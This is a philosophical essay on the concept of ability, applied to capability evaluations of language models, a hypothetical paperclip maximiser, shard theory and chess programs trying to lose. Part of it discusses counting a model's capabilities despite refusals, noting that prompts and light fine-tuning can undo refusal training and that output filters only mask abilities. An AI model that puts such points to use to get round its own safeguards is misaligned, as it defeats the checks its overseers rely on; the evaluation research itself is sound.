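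Mandelkern and colleagues add a case in which trying causes failure. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and it would stop being normal.

### Powers that vanish or stay hidden under test

Another group of problems comes from work on dispositions, such as fragility. A glass can be fragile even though it wouldn't break if someone struck it, which is a problem for what seems a natural definition of a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. For example, a crystal glass that would turn to steel just before the blow landed is fragile now, but it wouldn't break. Philosophers call whatever removes a power in this way a fink. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam stays fragile when struck, but the packing keeps it from breaking. Philosophers call the packing a mask.

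The paperclip machine could face either a fink or a mask. Suppose it has a sensor that detects any attempt to change its goal to staples and dumps all the metal into the sea before the change takes effect. The sensor is a fink because the machine now has ten units of metal and tools that bend wire, but would have no metal if it tried to make staples. A guard who stands at the end of the production line and crushes every staple before it is finished would be a mask.

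A power can also appear at the moment someone tests for it. A steel cup that turned to crystal when struck would break, but that wouldn't make it fragile beforehand. Similarly, an engineer who changes the machine's goal might install a staple press at the same time. The machine would then succeed if it tried, but only because the change that made it try also gave it the press it needed.

### Three repairs

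Michael Fara proposes to repair the analysis by defining ability directly in terms of dispositions. Conditionals fail to define both fragility and ability, so the fault may lie in conditionals generally. On his account, an agent is able to do A in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do A when she tries to in those circumstances. A glass in its packaging is still disposed to break, and the guarded machine is still disposed to make staples when it tries.

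Randolph Clarke objects that this describes something other than ability. If something would stop me whenever I tried, and I can't control whether it is there, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to do the thing, even if I remain competent to do it. The general and specific senses of ability are probably both involved here. A customer who needs staples today will agree with Clarke that the guarded machine can't make them, but Fara's account is more useful to a safety inspector who wants to know what will happen when the guard is away.

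Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but let the agent try something other than the action in question. On their account, S can do A if there is some "practically available" action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B. Suppose the golfer Jones aimed to the left of a tree and a freak gust blew his ball off course. He was able to make the shot, because he would have made it if he had aimed to the right. Similarly, David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper.

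Without a limit on which actions count as available, this account would make people able to do far too much. Suppose Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and doesn't know which. She would win if she tried to press the right one. Now suppose the buttons are in a falling aeroplane, where one turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. If the crew asked who could turn on the autopilot and Lizzie said "I can", they would be right to hold it against her. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore suggest that an action usually counts as available only if the agent could reasonably decide on it, which requires knowing that it would bring about the result or prevent it. This makes ability narrower than POWER, which counts whatever a perfect player could do from a given position. On this account, a machine that has a million chemical compounds, one of which would cure malaria,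 can't yet cure malaria if it doesn't know which one.

Availability also depends on the conversation. Suppose John tells Ann that he isn't able to come to dinner because he is going to a film. He would get to dinner if he tried, so the simple conditional analysis makes his statement false. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that it is true because John has decided against dinner, so he and Ann don't treat it as an option. If Ann replies that he is able to come, since he could skip the film, she makes dinner an option again and also says something true. People who disagree about the paperclip machine may differ in the same way, with one treating its goal as settled, as John treats his plans, and the other treating it as something that could change.

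Kittle objects that this repair leaves the hard part unexplained. If trying is just acting under another description, then asking whether the agent can try is again asking about ability. If practical availability doesn't explain what it is to be able to try, the analysis still gives wrong answers about people like Keith Lehrer's man who cannot bring himself to take a red sweet. If it does explain this, we can drop the conditional. Kittle also points out that we say a particle detector is able to detect the Higgs boson, though a detector can't reasonably decide on anything.

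Romy Jaster repairs the analysis by considering many possible situations instead of only the closest one. On her account, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do the thing. If the golfer sinks this putt in 95 of every 100 such situations, she has the ability, and today's miss was one of the other five. Ability also comes in degrees, which fits how people talk about golfers. The paperclip machine's indifference to staples doesn't reduce its ability to make them, because the proportion covers only situations in which it intends to.

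It is hard to decide which situations are relevant. Kittle gives an example against Mandelkern and colleagues, who assess general abilities under "normal" conditions, but it also bears on Jaster's view. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both have the ability, but no single set of conditions would let both show it. Testing language models raises the same problem, since a question worded to suit one model may not suit another.

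### Trying without a mind

Moore and his successors were writing about people, and it is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to such models without assuming that they are agents. They begin with three requirements for any account of what a model can do, and illustrate them with the example of Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

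The first is reliability. If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so we would want to see him judge many. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and produces random tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a correct answer to any question, but it is able to do hardly anything. How reliable a model must be depends on the task. With hate speech, we may be concerned if a model produces it in even one situation.

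A good account must also distinguish competence from performance. Kevin doesn't lose his ability when somebody dims the lights. Similarly, a model's capability can stay the same even when its results change a great deal with the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing each token, or the way text is split into tokens.

Finally, success by coincidence must not count. Kevin may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the worn ones happen to be forgeries. Harding and Sharadin give real examples of both. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that simple shortcuts could explain much of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which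 the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse. GPT-4, a later model, had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners implicitly count a model as capable of a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds. This view meets the first two requirements but not the third, so they add a conditional. On their account, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which its output reliably succeeds if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for convenience, but their account doesn't depend on whether it is really trying.

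### What is 23 + 34?

Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether an output is directed at a task by changing the input in two ways. If it is, the output should change when the problem itself changes (a relevant change) and stay the same when only the wording does (an irrelevant change).

Suppose someone asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and it answers 57. Changing 23 to 24 is a relevant change. Asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" is an irrelevant one. Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, or to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it again answers 57. The answer is correct in all three cases, but the changes separate them:

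| Instruction before the question | Expected answer after changing 23 to 24 | Expected answer after rewording | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question is | 57 | 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Varies | Varies | No |

We can test the rival explanations in the same way. If the model in the second row is only repeating the number it was given, its answer should change if the user changes 57 to 61 in the instruction.

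An output can rightly pass this test and still be wrong, since people often try and fail. But the test can't distinguish some failed attempts from deliberate errors. Suppose a model's answers are always one too high, so that it gives 58 for the original question and 59 after the change. Its answers change when they should and otherwise stay the same, so by this test it is trying to add and failing. A model that worked out the right answer and then deliberately added one would behave identically. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way of applying their definition, which depends on the best explanation of the output, and they accept that behaviour may not settle which explanation is best. In some cases, researchers would have to examine the computation inside the model. The test is also hard to use where every change to the input is relevant, as in translation, where almost any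 rewording of a sentence changes what the model has to translate.

### Five steps, and what happens to refusals

Harding and Sharadin turn their account into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as success at the task, and write many queries that call for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different styles of prompt, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Put every query to the model and collect the outputs.
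4. Use a test fixed in advance to check whether each output is directed at the task, and discard the outputs that aren't.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds in the outputs that remain, conclude that it is able to do the task. If there is no such set, conclude that it isn't.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a fraudulent email aimed at a bank's staff, and the model refuses. The evaluator changes the bank to a hospital, which would require a different email, and gets the same refusal. Because the output didn't change when the task did, the evaluator discards it. If the model refuses 190 of 200 such requests and writes nine convincing emails in the other ten, an ordinary score would be 4.5 per cent. Discarding the refusals gives a success rate of 90 per cent from ten attempts. The 190 refusals are evidence about inclination, and Harding and Sharadin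 agree that evaluators should often measure and report how likely a model is to try.

Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain what training a model to refuse does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more common. They argue that, for most capabilities, this changes how often the model tries but has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. Developers make relatively few changes to the model at this stage and usually penalise large departures from its earlier outputs. A small amount of further training can also undo the effect, and users can often get round it with the right prompt. These are good reasons to think the skill survives in current models, although they don't show that it would survive every kind of training.

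Prompts can affect either a model's inclination or its ability. Giving a model several solved examples can show it which task to attempt. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed if it tries.

A filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs before they reach the user works like the guard at the end of the staple line. If the filter were perfect, the model and filter together could not produce those outputs for anyone. The model alone would still have the general ability to produce them, which the filter masks.

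The last step supports positive conclusions more strongly than negative ones. Success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model is able to do something, but an evaluator who has tried twenty styles of prompt without success hasn't shown that a twenty-first would fail.

### When almost nothing is left to count

The more outputs an evaluator discards, the less evidence remains. Harding and Sharadin concede this, and advise caution about any task that a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. Suppose a model refuses 997 of 1,000 requests and succeeds in the other three. Even if it succeeded in only half of its attempts on average, it would have a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three. If it had instead succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts, we could be fairly confident that its success rate was above 97 per cent.

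The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative. If the model refuses whenever a request looks dangerous, and harder requests look more dangerous, the three it answered were probably easy. More queries of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators in this position might look for signs of the capability in the model's internal states.

In the extreme case, training works perfectly and no prompt makes the model try to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin say we would want to say the model has lost this ability, although we might also judge that it would produce hate speech if it tried. They aren't sure that this conditional is either definitely true or definitely false, because their notion of trying is so thin.

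If their account needs repair here, they would adopt the notion of practical availability from Mandelkern and colleagues. For a language model, they would measure an action's availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as doing it. This gives the answer they want about the perfectly trained model, but it creates a serious problem, because the probability that a model does something depends partly on its inclination, which the conditional was meant to keep out of the measure of ability.

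### Changing a system until it tries

An evaluator with too few attempts to count can change something so that the model tries more often. The results are evidence about the original model only if it is still the same model after the change.

Harding and Sharadin think it makes sense to treat a feature of the set-up as part of the model if evaluators keep it fixed across all their evaluations of that model, and as a background condition if they vary it. They identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt, the filter and the method for choosing tokens are then background conditions, so an evaluator who finds a prompt that gets round a refusal has learned something about the original model. If developers build complicated machinery around a model, such as a program that chains together many calls to it, Harding and Sharadin would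 treat the result as a new model.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, changes the parameters and so also produces a new model. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) identify the subject of a test in the same way in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They want evaluators to give a system's name and version, state whether it is a fine-tuned variant, and separately record settings, tools and limits on computation as the context in which the system ran.

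By this rule, the paperclip machine is still the same machine after the forged order, which changes only what it receives. The engineer's edit is less clear. If engineers routinely run the planner with different goals, the goal is a background condition, and the machine is still the same one when it makes staples after the edit. If every test has used the paperclip goal, we have reason to count the goal as part of the machine, and the staple maker as a different machine. Harding and Sharadin admit that where to draw the boundary is largely a matter of convention and should depend on what is useful for evaluation. So both sides can describe the edit correctly if they say what they are holding fixed.

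A trained network usually has no separate line of code that specifies its goal. To change the goal from the inside, an engineer has to change parameters that may also hold the network's skills, and under Harding and Sharadin's convention, a network with changed parameters counts as a new model.

Success after fine-tuning can still be indirect evidence of what the original model could do. Harding and Sharadin argue that if a model learns a task with very little further training, compared with the computation used to train it originally, it probably had the ability already. They suggest that the amount of computation required might even measure how hard an ability is to elicit. With heavier training, it becomes more likely that the training supplied the skill, just as the engineer supplied a staple press along with the new goal. If the paperclip machine makes good staples within an hour of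 a small adjustment, it could very probably make them before. If it first needs a month of practice on staples, its success is mainly evidence that it can be turned into a staple maker.

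## The case that an agent unable to want an outcome cannot bring it about

An engineer can find out what the paperclip machine would do if it tried to make staples for their own sake by changing its goal. The machine would never make that change itself if it would mean making fewer clips. People who say the machine can't make staples think this unwillingness is itself a limit on its ability. On their view, an agent that has no way of coming to want an outcome can produce it only by accident or as a means to something else.

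### The red sweets

The best-known example comes from a 1968 article by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets, some of which are small, round and red. He has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one he would take it, since his arm works and the bowl is within reach. But he can't choose to, so Lehrer concludes that he is "utterly unable to touch one". *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* (Southwood and Gilabert, 2016) pairs this with Susan Wolf's case, in which the victim of an attack on a dark street would scream if she chose to, but is too frightened even to consider it.

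The conditional analysis counts both people as able, because it checks only whether an attempt would succeed. If $T$ is the event that Lehrer's man tries to take a red sweet and $A$ the event that he takes one, then $P(T)$ is zero, and the usual definition of a conditional probability gives

$$P(A \mid T)=\frac{P(A \text{ and } T)}{P(T)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

We could not get this number from any record of his behaviour. We believe he would succeed because we know about his arm and the bowl, but the example is meant to make us doubt that these are all that matter.

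Replacing "try" with something else doesn't help much. Donald Davidson suggested that a person can do a thing intentionally if she would do it given beliefs and desires that made it reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Lehrer's man is incapable of having the desire too. Roderick Chisholm added a second condition, which Kittle sets out, that an outcome is directly in someone's power only if no cause already in place is sufficient for her not undertaking it. This condition implies, as Lehrer wanted, that the man can't take a red sweet. But if every event has sufficient causes, it also implies that nothing a person fails to undertake was directly in her power.

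### Incapacities that nobody wants to cure

Lehrer's man might be glad to lose his aversion, but other incapacities come from what a person cares about most, and she would resist losing them. Harry Frankfurt calls the force behind them "volitional necessity". A person subject to it cannot bring herself to act against what she cares about, but she doesn't usually feel overpowered, because she endorses the constraint.

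Frankfurt also argued that people need limits of this kind. According to a reply to him, *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, he held that unless we discover limits to what we can care about, our decisions will be arbitrary and our wills too empty to be autonomous. Similarly, a planner without a rule for scoring plans could list a million of them and have no basis for carrying out any. The paperclip goal gives the machine a basis for choosing, and in doing so rules out staples.

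Bernard Williams (1993), in *Moral Incapacity*, discusses a related group of cases, in which people say, usually as praise, that someone was not capable of a certain act. He describes such incapacities as "themselves an expression of the moral life". For example, a treasurer who says she couldn't steal from a widows' fund is expressing her moral character, not reporting a phobia.

Williams distinguishes moral from psychological incapacity by whether the person could arrive at it through deliberation. The treasurer concludes, or could conclude, "I can't" by thinking about what to do, whereas a horror of red sweets doesn't come from thinking. Martin Luther's "Here I stand. I can do no other" is the usual example of moral incapacity. *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* observes that people who quote Luther don't regard his incapacity as a deficit, and that it seems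 to add weight to his decision.

A sceptic may doubt that Luther was incapable of anything. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) discusses this doubt and two other difficulties: some apparent moral incapacities seem to involve no deliberation, actual or possible, and moral incapacities can conflict. Suppose a man can't break a promise and can't abandon an injured stranger, and then meets the stranger on his way to keep the promise. He will do one of the things he supposedly couldn't do. The paper answers that each incapacity holds other things being equal, which still leaves a real kind of necessity.

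The paperclip machine doesn't have this problem, since it can compare any two losses by counting clips. It resembles Luther more than Lehrer's man, because it refuses to make staples when that would mean fewer clips, and it does so because its decision-making is working properly.

### A search that never returns staples

Suppose the machine has ten units of metal and simple tools, and can sell staples once. If it makes $k$ staples and sells each for wire worth $w$ clips, its final number of clips is

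$$U(k)=(10-k)+wk=10-(1-w)k$$

The best plan is to make no staples when a staple sells for less than one clip's worth of wire, and ten when it sells for more. If a staple sells for half a clip's worth ($w=1/2$), making ten staples would leave the machine with five clips instead of ten, so its planner rejects that plan.

We can now state the argument for an optimiser with a fixed goal:

1. The machine carries out only the plans that its search returns.
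2. The search returns only plans with the highest expected number of clips.
3. A plan that gives up clips for staples for good never has the highest number, because the machine could put the same metal into clips.
4. The machine therefore never carries out such a plan, however much metal and skill it has, and so it is unable to.

The argument doesn't cover staples that cost no clips. If $w$ is exactly 1, all eleven plans tie, and the way the planner breaks ties decides how many staples it makes. Tie-breaking also decides what it does with scraps of wire that are too short for a clip but long enough for a staple. The argument also assumes that the planner makes no mistakes about its options, which isn't true of any real planner.

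The difficult step is from "never" to "unable", and Southwood and Gilabert offer some support for it. If an act requires a choice that an agent is incapable of making, then every route to the act is blocked, and they find it hard to see how the agent could still be able to do it. People sometimes have another route, such as a reflex or a habit, but the machine has none because everything it does passes through the planner.

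### Why the crude version proves too much

The simplest argument from "never" to "unable" is that a fixed procedure in fixed circumstances does one thing, and therefore can't do anything else. Philosophers have argued over a similar claim about people. *When a Free Act Costs a Motive* (McDougal, 2022) discusses Robert Adams's example of Jack, a tourist at the cathedral in Chartres whose only motive is to see everything. He would do better to leave early and find a nice hotel, but he stays. If people's motives settle what they do, Jack couldn't leave without having different motives. Fred Feldman concluded that, in that case, leaving isn't open to Jack at two o'clock.

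McDougal points out that this doesn't follow. Let $M$ stand for Jack's having only this motive, $L$ for his leaving, and $\Box$ for "necessarily". The supposition is

$$\Box(M \rightarrow \neg L)$$

Together with $M$, it implies that Jack doesn't leave. It doesn't imply that he necessarily stays ($\Box\neg L$) unless he also has his motive necessarily. To conclude that he can't leave, Feldman must also assume that people are able to do only what their available motives would lead them to do, and that Jack couldn't have been motivated differently.

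Critics of Feldman's view also object to its consequences. McDougal imagines Cruella, who has a chance to torture a lost puppy and motives cruel enough to ensure that she does. If she can do nothing else, torturing the puppy can't be wrong, and neither can anything else that anyone does from motives.

The crude argument leads to equally strange conclusions about the factory machine. If the machine bends a clip on its left-hand press, the argument implies that it was unable to use the identical press on the right. If it made its ten clips on Monday, it was unable to wait until Tuesday. Likewise, a tennis player who holds the ball for a moment longer was unable to serve in that moment. On this reasoning, agents never have abilities they don't use, so "able to" comes to mean the same as "does". The argument rules out the machine's ability to make staples only by also ruling out its ability to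 use the right-hand press, so it doesn't establish anything about wanting.

McDougal's own account is that Jack can leave, but would have to give up too much to do so. McDougal compares him to Deirdre, who is carrying her small daughter on one hip when her son asks her to pick him up too. She can lift him, but she needs both hands, so she would first have to put her daughter down, which would cause a massive tantrum. Jack could likewise leave, but only by giving up a motive that it is better for him to keep. Applied to the machine, this suggests that it can make staples, but only by sacrificing its goal, and that the loss, counted in clips, is always too great. But Deirdre could decide to accept the tantrum, and it is less clear that the machine could decide to accept the loss of clips.

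### What the agent could be moved to do

A narrower argument still distinguishes Deirdre from the machine. Its test is whether new information, a better offer, a threat or anything else could get the agent to act without changing its final goal. Jack would leave the cathedral if he smelled smoke. Lehrer's man, we may suppose, would not take a red sweet for any sum of money.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, notes that what people can bring themselves to do very often depends on threats and incentives. One of his examples is a doctor who can't bring himself to work four extra hours a week to help a dozen more patients, but would do so for slightly more pay. Estlund lets his opponents call this an "incapacity", though he says it may be tempting to call it simple unwillingness.

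The two arguments give different answers about acts that never happen:

| Act that never happens | Crude argument | Narrower argument |
|---|---|---|
| Jack leaves at two o'clock | Unable | Able, since smoke would move him |
| The machine uses its right-hand press | Unable | Able, since a fault in the other press would move it |
| The machine makes staples and sells them at a profit in clips | Unable | Able, since a good order would move it |
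| Lehrer's man takes a red sweet | Unable | Unable |
| The machine makes staples at what it knows to be a lasting loss of clips | Unable | Unable |

No offer could get a profit-maximising machine to make staples at a loss, because any offer large enough to sway it would make the staples profitable. Threats fail for the same reason. Arguing wouldn't help either. Luther's stand rested on beliefs, so scripture or plain reason could still change his mind, as he said himself. The machine's final goal doesn't rest on a belief about what is worth having, so refuting its beliefs would leave the goal unchanged.

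The narrower argument applies only where the machine can't rewrite its goal or isn't offered a bargain that gives it reason to. If a buyer offered wire for a million clips on condition that the machine first rewrite itself to value staples, the machine might accept, since a final goal can change when the change serves it. The machine would then have come to want staples without an engineer interfering.

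With that restriction, the argument seems sound to me for one sense of "can't", but its conclusion only rules out an act described in a particular way. The machine can't knowingly make staples if that means fewer clips in the long run, but it can make staples, and does so for anyone who pays enough.

In another of Estlund's examples, some people couldn't bring themselves to walk onto a glass bridge thousands of feet above a canyon, even to save a life. Estlund then imagines a man who can't cross to save a person but can cross to save any cat. He has the legs and nerves to cross but lacks concern for people. A machine that bends wire for paying customers, but not for a hospital that merely needs staples, is in the same position.

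### Two kinds of ability, or two things people confuse

We can accept Lehrer's example and keep the conditional analysis by distinguishing psychological from non-psychological ability, a strategy that the Stanford Encyclopedia finds in the work of Rogers Albritton. Lehrer's man has the non-psychological ability to take a red sweet but lacks the psychological one. The paperclip machine would likewise have only the non-psychological kind of ability. The entry objects that our ordinary notion of ability seems to include both requirements, so an analysis of only one does not capture what we ordinarily mean. That is a reasonable objection to a definition of the English word, but not to someone who needs only the non-psychological notion and says so.

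Kadri Vihvelin makes the bolder claim that the victim in Wolf's example is able to scream, since she knows how to and doesn't have laryngitis. According to Vihvelin, the woman lacks the ability to bring herself to scream, and people who call her unable to scream are confusing the two abilities.

Southwood and Gilabert reply by asking what "bringing oneself" to do something involves. If it involves choosing by deliberation, then Vihvelin is right that the victim may still be able to scream, because terror could shut down her deliberation and leave her able to scream spontaneously. But a conditional analysis in terms of deliberate choice would give wrong answers in other cases. For example, if a friend throws a cricket ball at you as you come through her front door, you may be able to catch it, even though it would hit the vase if you stopped to deliberate.

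If bringing oneself to act instead involves choice of any kind, and nothing counts as an action without it, the cricket ball is no longer a problem. But an agent who is incapable of choosing then has no route to the act. If Vihvelin denies that blocked routes make the victim unable to scream, she can't use blocked routes to explain why the victim is unable to bring herself to scream.

This is a good argument against Vihvelin's diagnosis, but a weaker argument that the machine can't make staples. Much depends on what it means to be incapable of a choice. Southwood and Gilabert leave this open, but suggest in a note that it might mean being robustly disposed not to make the choice. By that standard, a loving father who would never, under any pressure, push his child off a pier is incapable of choosing to, and it would follow that he is unable to push a small child. Williams might well agree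 and mean it as praise, but a stranger worried about the height of the railings would want to count the father as able to push the child.

### Selfish Bill

Estlund's main argument that people can be able to do what they are unable to will rests on a moral requirement. In his example, Bill dumps his household garbage by the side of the road. He has no phobia, compulsion or illness, but he is so selfish that he can't thoroughly will to wrap the garbage and take it to the kerb. Bill is obviously required not to dump it. If nobody is required to do what they are unable to do, then Bill is able to stop, despite being unable to will it.

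Estlund proposes a definition that fits this result, on which someone is able to do a thing exactly when she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. As Estlund later puts it, Bill is able to take his garbage out but can't bring himself to do it. Estlund doesn't extend the argument to addictions, phobias or compulsions, so it doesn't settle the case of Lehrer's man, or perhaps that of Wolf's victim.

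David Wiens objects that giving up doesn't always mean the same thing. Danny starts writing a book and abandons it as soon as it becomes hard work. Claudia works hard at hers, but eventually abandons it because she dreads how readers will receive it. Wiens would count Danny as able to write a book and Claudia as unable, because Claudia fails despite trying in good faith.

In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) gives the example of Tal, a lawyer who gives up his practice to write. After months of hard work, he very reluctantly returns to the law because he misses being a lawyer. By Wiens's standard, Tal is unable to write a book, even though he has only made a difficult decision not to. Estlund also describes Janna, who keeps her investments out of apartheid South Africa for a long time, forgoing tens of thousands of dollars, but finally gives in. Wiens's standard would imply that she is unable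 to keep her money out and therefore has no obligation to do so.

Estlund accepts that a motive can destroy an ability. Most people climbing a very tall ladder will reach rungs they won't climb without a good reason, but he doesn't count this as inability. Higher up, fear may leave a climber trembling, breathless or unable to think straight, and at that point further effort wouldn't help. For Estlund, a motive removes an ability when it breaks down the process of acting, not when it merely outweighs the alternative. The machine's preference for clips doesn't impair its planner or its tools, so on this account it is able to make staples.

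The moral half of Estlund's case transfers less easily. Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, accepts what Estlund says about Bill, but then imagines a Bill who could have done little or nothing to become less selfish. Anti-dumping classes and reading about the environment would not have changed him. Southwood thinks it far from obvious that this Bill acts wrongly. He adds that even Scrooge reformed, so such people must be extremely rare.

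The paperclip machine is like the second Bill because its goal is fixed by stipulation. If the machine was never obliged to make staples, we can't use an obligation to show that it is able to make them. The inference from Bill to the machine must then rest on Estlund's definition, which he presents as one plausible account among several.

### Whether it is up to the machine

Randolph Clarke's objection to Fara suggests a compromise. Clarke allows that an agent may still have a capacity when an obstacle outside her control would stop her from exercising it, but he says that it is then not up to her whether she exercises it. The same could be true when the obstacle is a goal that the agent didn't choose. The machine would then have the capacity to make staples, but whoever could change its goal would decide whether it made them for their own sake.

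But the machine didn't choose to value paperclips either. If exercising a capacity is up to an agent only when the agent chose its goals, then making clips isn't up to the machine, yet nobody concludes that it is unable to make them. If "up to the agent" means only that the result depends on what the agent decides, then making no staples is up to the machine, since it considered staples and decided on clips. On either reading, the same holds for clips and staples, so Clarke's point doesn't show that the machine is able to make clips but unable to make staples.

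### Why somebody is asking

Kittle discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who watches a child drown in a lake because somebody has tied him to a chair. Ben has the general ability to swim but not the specific one. We should say that he couldn't save the child when deciding whether to blame him, even though we should say that he can swim when choosing a lifeguard for next summer.

An agent's will can be treated in the same two ways, and which is appropriate depends on why we are asking. Blame depends on the agent's own will, including why she couldn't bring herself to act. Bill's selfishness does not excuse him, but the person on the canyon's edge is partly excused by her fear of heights. Estlund would withdraw that excuse if she could cross the bridge for a cat.

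For planning around an agent as it is, the reliability of its unwillingness matters more than the source. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but would never write it if he accepted. An editor who needs the review by June should ask somebody else, even though the professor could write it. Similarly, the owner of a staple shop next to the paperclip factory can rely on the machine never to make staples at a loss while it has its present goal.

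That reliance fails once the goal may change. If someone else might give the machine a new goal, we can no longer hold the old one fixed, and an answer that counts wanting as part of ability will mislead. It would imply that a good planner with a warehouse of steel poses no risk of making staples, because the planner currently ranks staples last. The person asking needs to know how much metal there is, what the tools can do, and whether the planner would work as well with a different goal.

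## The case that skills are tied to the goals they were learned for, and its tests

An engineer can make the paperclip machine produce staples by editing one line of its code, without changing its planner. A trained neural network has no line of code that sets its goal. Its parameters may hold its goals and skills together, and it may not contain a general planner. People who think skills are tied to goals suggest that a network trained to achieve X may consist largely of habits that were rewarded for achieving X. It has had no practice at achieving not-X and no feedback on it.

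Suppose a network learned to make clips by trial and error, with a reward for each finished clip. Over millions of attempts, it learned how hard to press on wire of a given thickness and when to stop bending. If its owners now want staples, its skill at cutting wire is still useful. But it has also learned to keep bending until the wire doubles back, which ruins a staple, and it has never learned how sharp a point must be to pierce paper, because clips don't have to. If trained networks are like this, the network lacks part of the skill of making staples as well as the aim.

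### Reward as a chisel

Alexander Turner's criticism of his own work on POWER concerned what reward does in training. He had set out his view of reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he wrote that it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He treats reward as a cause of changes in the agent's network, whereas researchers often treat it as a statement of what the agent should want. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish, moving towards it and picking it up.

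He then imagines the robot discovering that a human delivers the reward by pressing a button. The robot could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason to expect it to, because training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish but not any about the button.

The same reasoning applies to skills. Training on reward can only strengthen what a network does, so a network that never tries to make anything like a staple gets no feedback on making staples. Some textbook proofs show that a learning algorithm will eventually find the best policy, but only under conditions that Turner thinks no real agent meets. One such condition is that the agent tries every action at least once, which would soon kill a real agent.

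In a footnote, Turner suggests that networks learn most easily by extending what they have already learned. Someone who already runs away from wolves can, after being frightened by a bear, easily learn to run from large furry animals in general. Old habits would then help with some new goals but not others, and Turner doesn't conclude that a trained network would be bad at a new goal. He also limits the essay to algorithms that adjust behaviour directly in response to reward, and says that he has not yet analysed language models, which learn from a great deal of text before they receive any reward.

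Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. For example, a baby who has often enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard, which pushes the baby towards plans that end in drinking juice. The baby's planner makes these plans, and the shard influences the planner in ways that led to juice in the past.

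Shard theory ties only part of the baby's skill to its goals. Each shard has its own strategies, but all the baby's shards use the same planner and the same picture of the world, which the baby learned mostly by predicting what it would see and hear. If the baby came to hate juice, it would still know where its parents keep it. By the end of 2022, proponents of shard theory had not given a precise definition of a shard or a method for finding one in a network, so the theory included no estimate of how much skill a network would lose if its goal changed.

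Pope and Nora Belrose make a related argument in the 2024 AI Optimists essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They reject "goal realism", their term for the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system. If goals are not distinct things, an engineer cannot take one out and replace it.

Some critics reply that training on reward can itself produce a planner inside the network. If the reward depends on solving many unfamiliar problems, a network that plans will score better than one that relies on habits, so training will favour it. Both sides could be right about different networks. A planner is of little use to a network that has only ever made one kind of clip, but very useful to one that must handle any order a customer sends. The retargetability theorems don't show whether a given network contains a planner, because they are about the training procedure.

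### A chess program told to lose

Chess programs are a useful example because many of them separate looking ahead from judging positions. A search works through possible moves and replies. It can't reach the end of most games, so it stops after some number of moves, and an evaluation function scores the resulting positions. Programmers used to write this function by hand, but in many newer programs it is a neural network trained on many games in which both sides tried to win.

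Suppose we tell such a program to get itself checkmated, without resigning, by an opponent who is also trying to be checkmated. The search still works, because the rules haven't changed, and a search that can find a forced win four moves away can find a forced loss at the same distance. It is less clear what to do with the evaluation. The obvious idea is to reverse its sign, so that positions that used to score badly now score well.

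A chess program with its evaluation reversed can lose on purpose to an opponent who is willing to win. In *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, Birchfield (2021) told an online forum for chess programmers about a version of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, modified to try to lose. One member replied that the developer of another program, Andscacs, had once reversed its evaluation, and that the result always lost, so even a draw against it proved impossible.

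Reversing the sign is a mistake against an opponent who doesn't want to win. H. G. Muller explained in the same discussion that a player who wants to lose should begin much as if he wanted to win. He needs a large advantage in pieces to strip the opponent of nearly everything but a king and a few pawns, and then force the opponent to checkmate him.

In *10 years of Computer Chess*, a 2012 forum discussion, Uri Blass gives a position in which Black can force White to deliver checkmate. Black has a queen, and White has only a king and two pawns. Black moves the queen to guard every free square next to White's king, so White's only legal move is a pawn push that gives checkmate. Black couldn't have forced this without the extra queen. Blass adds that a player trying to lose can also capture too much, since an opponent with too few pieces left can't deliver checkmate.

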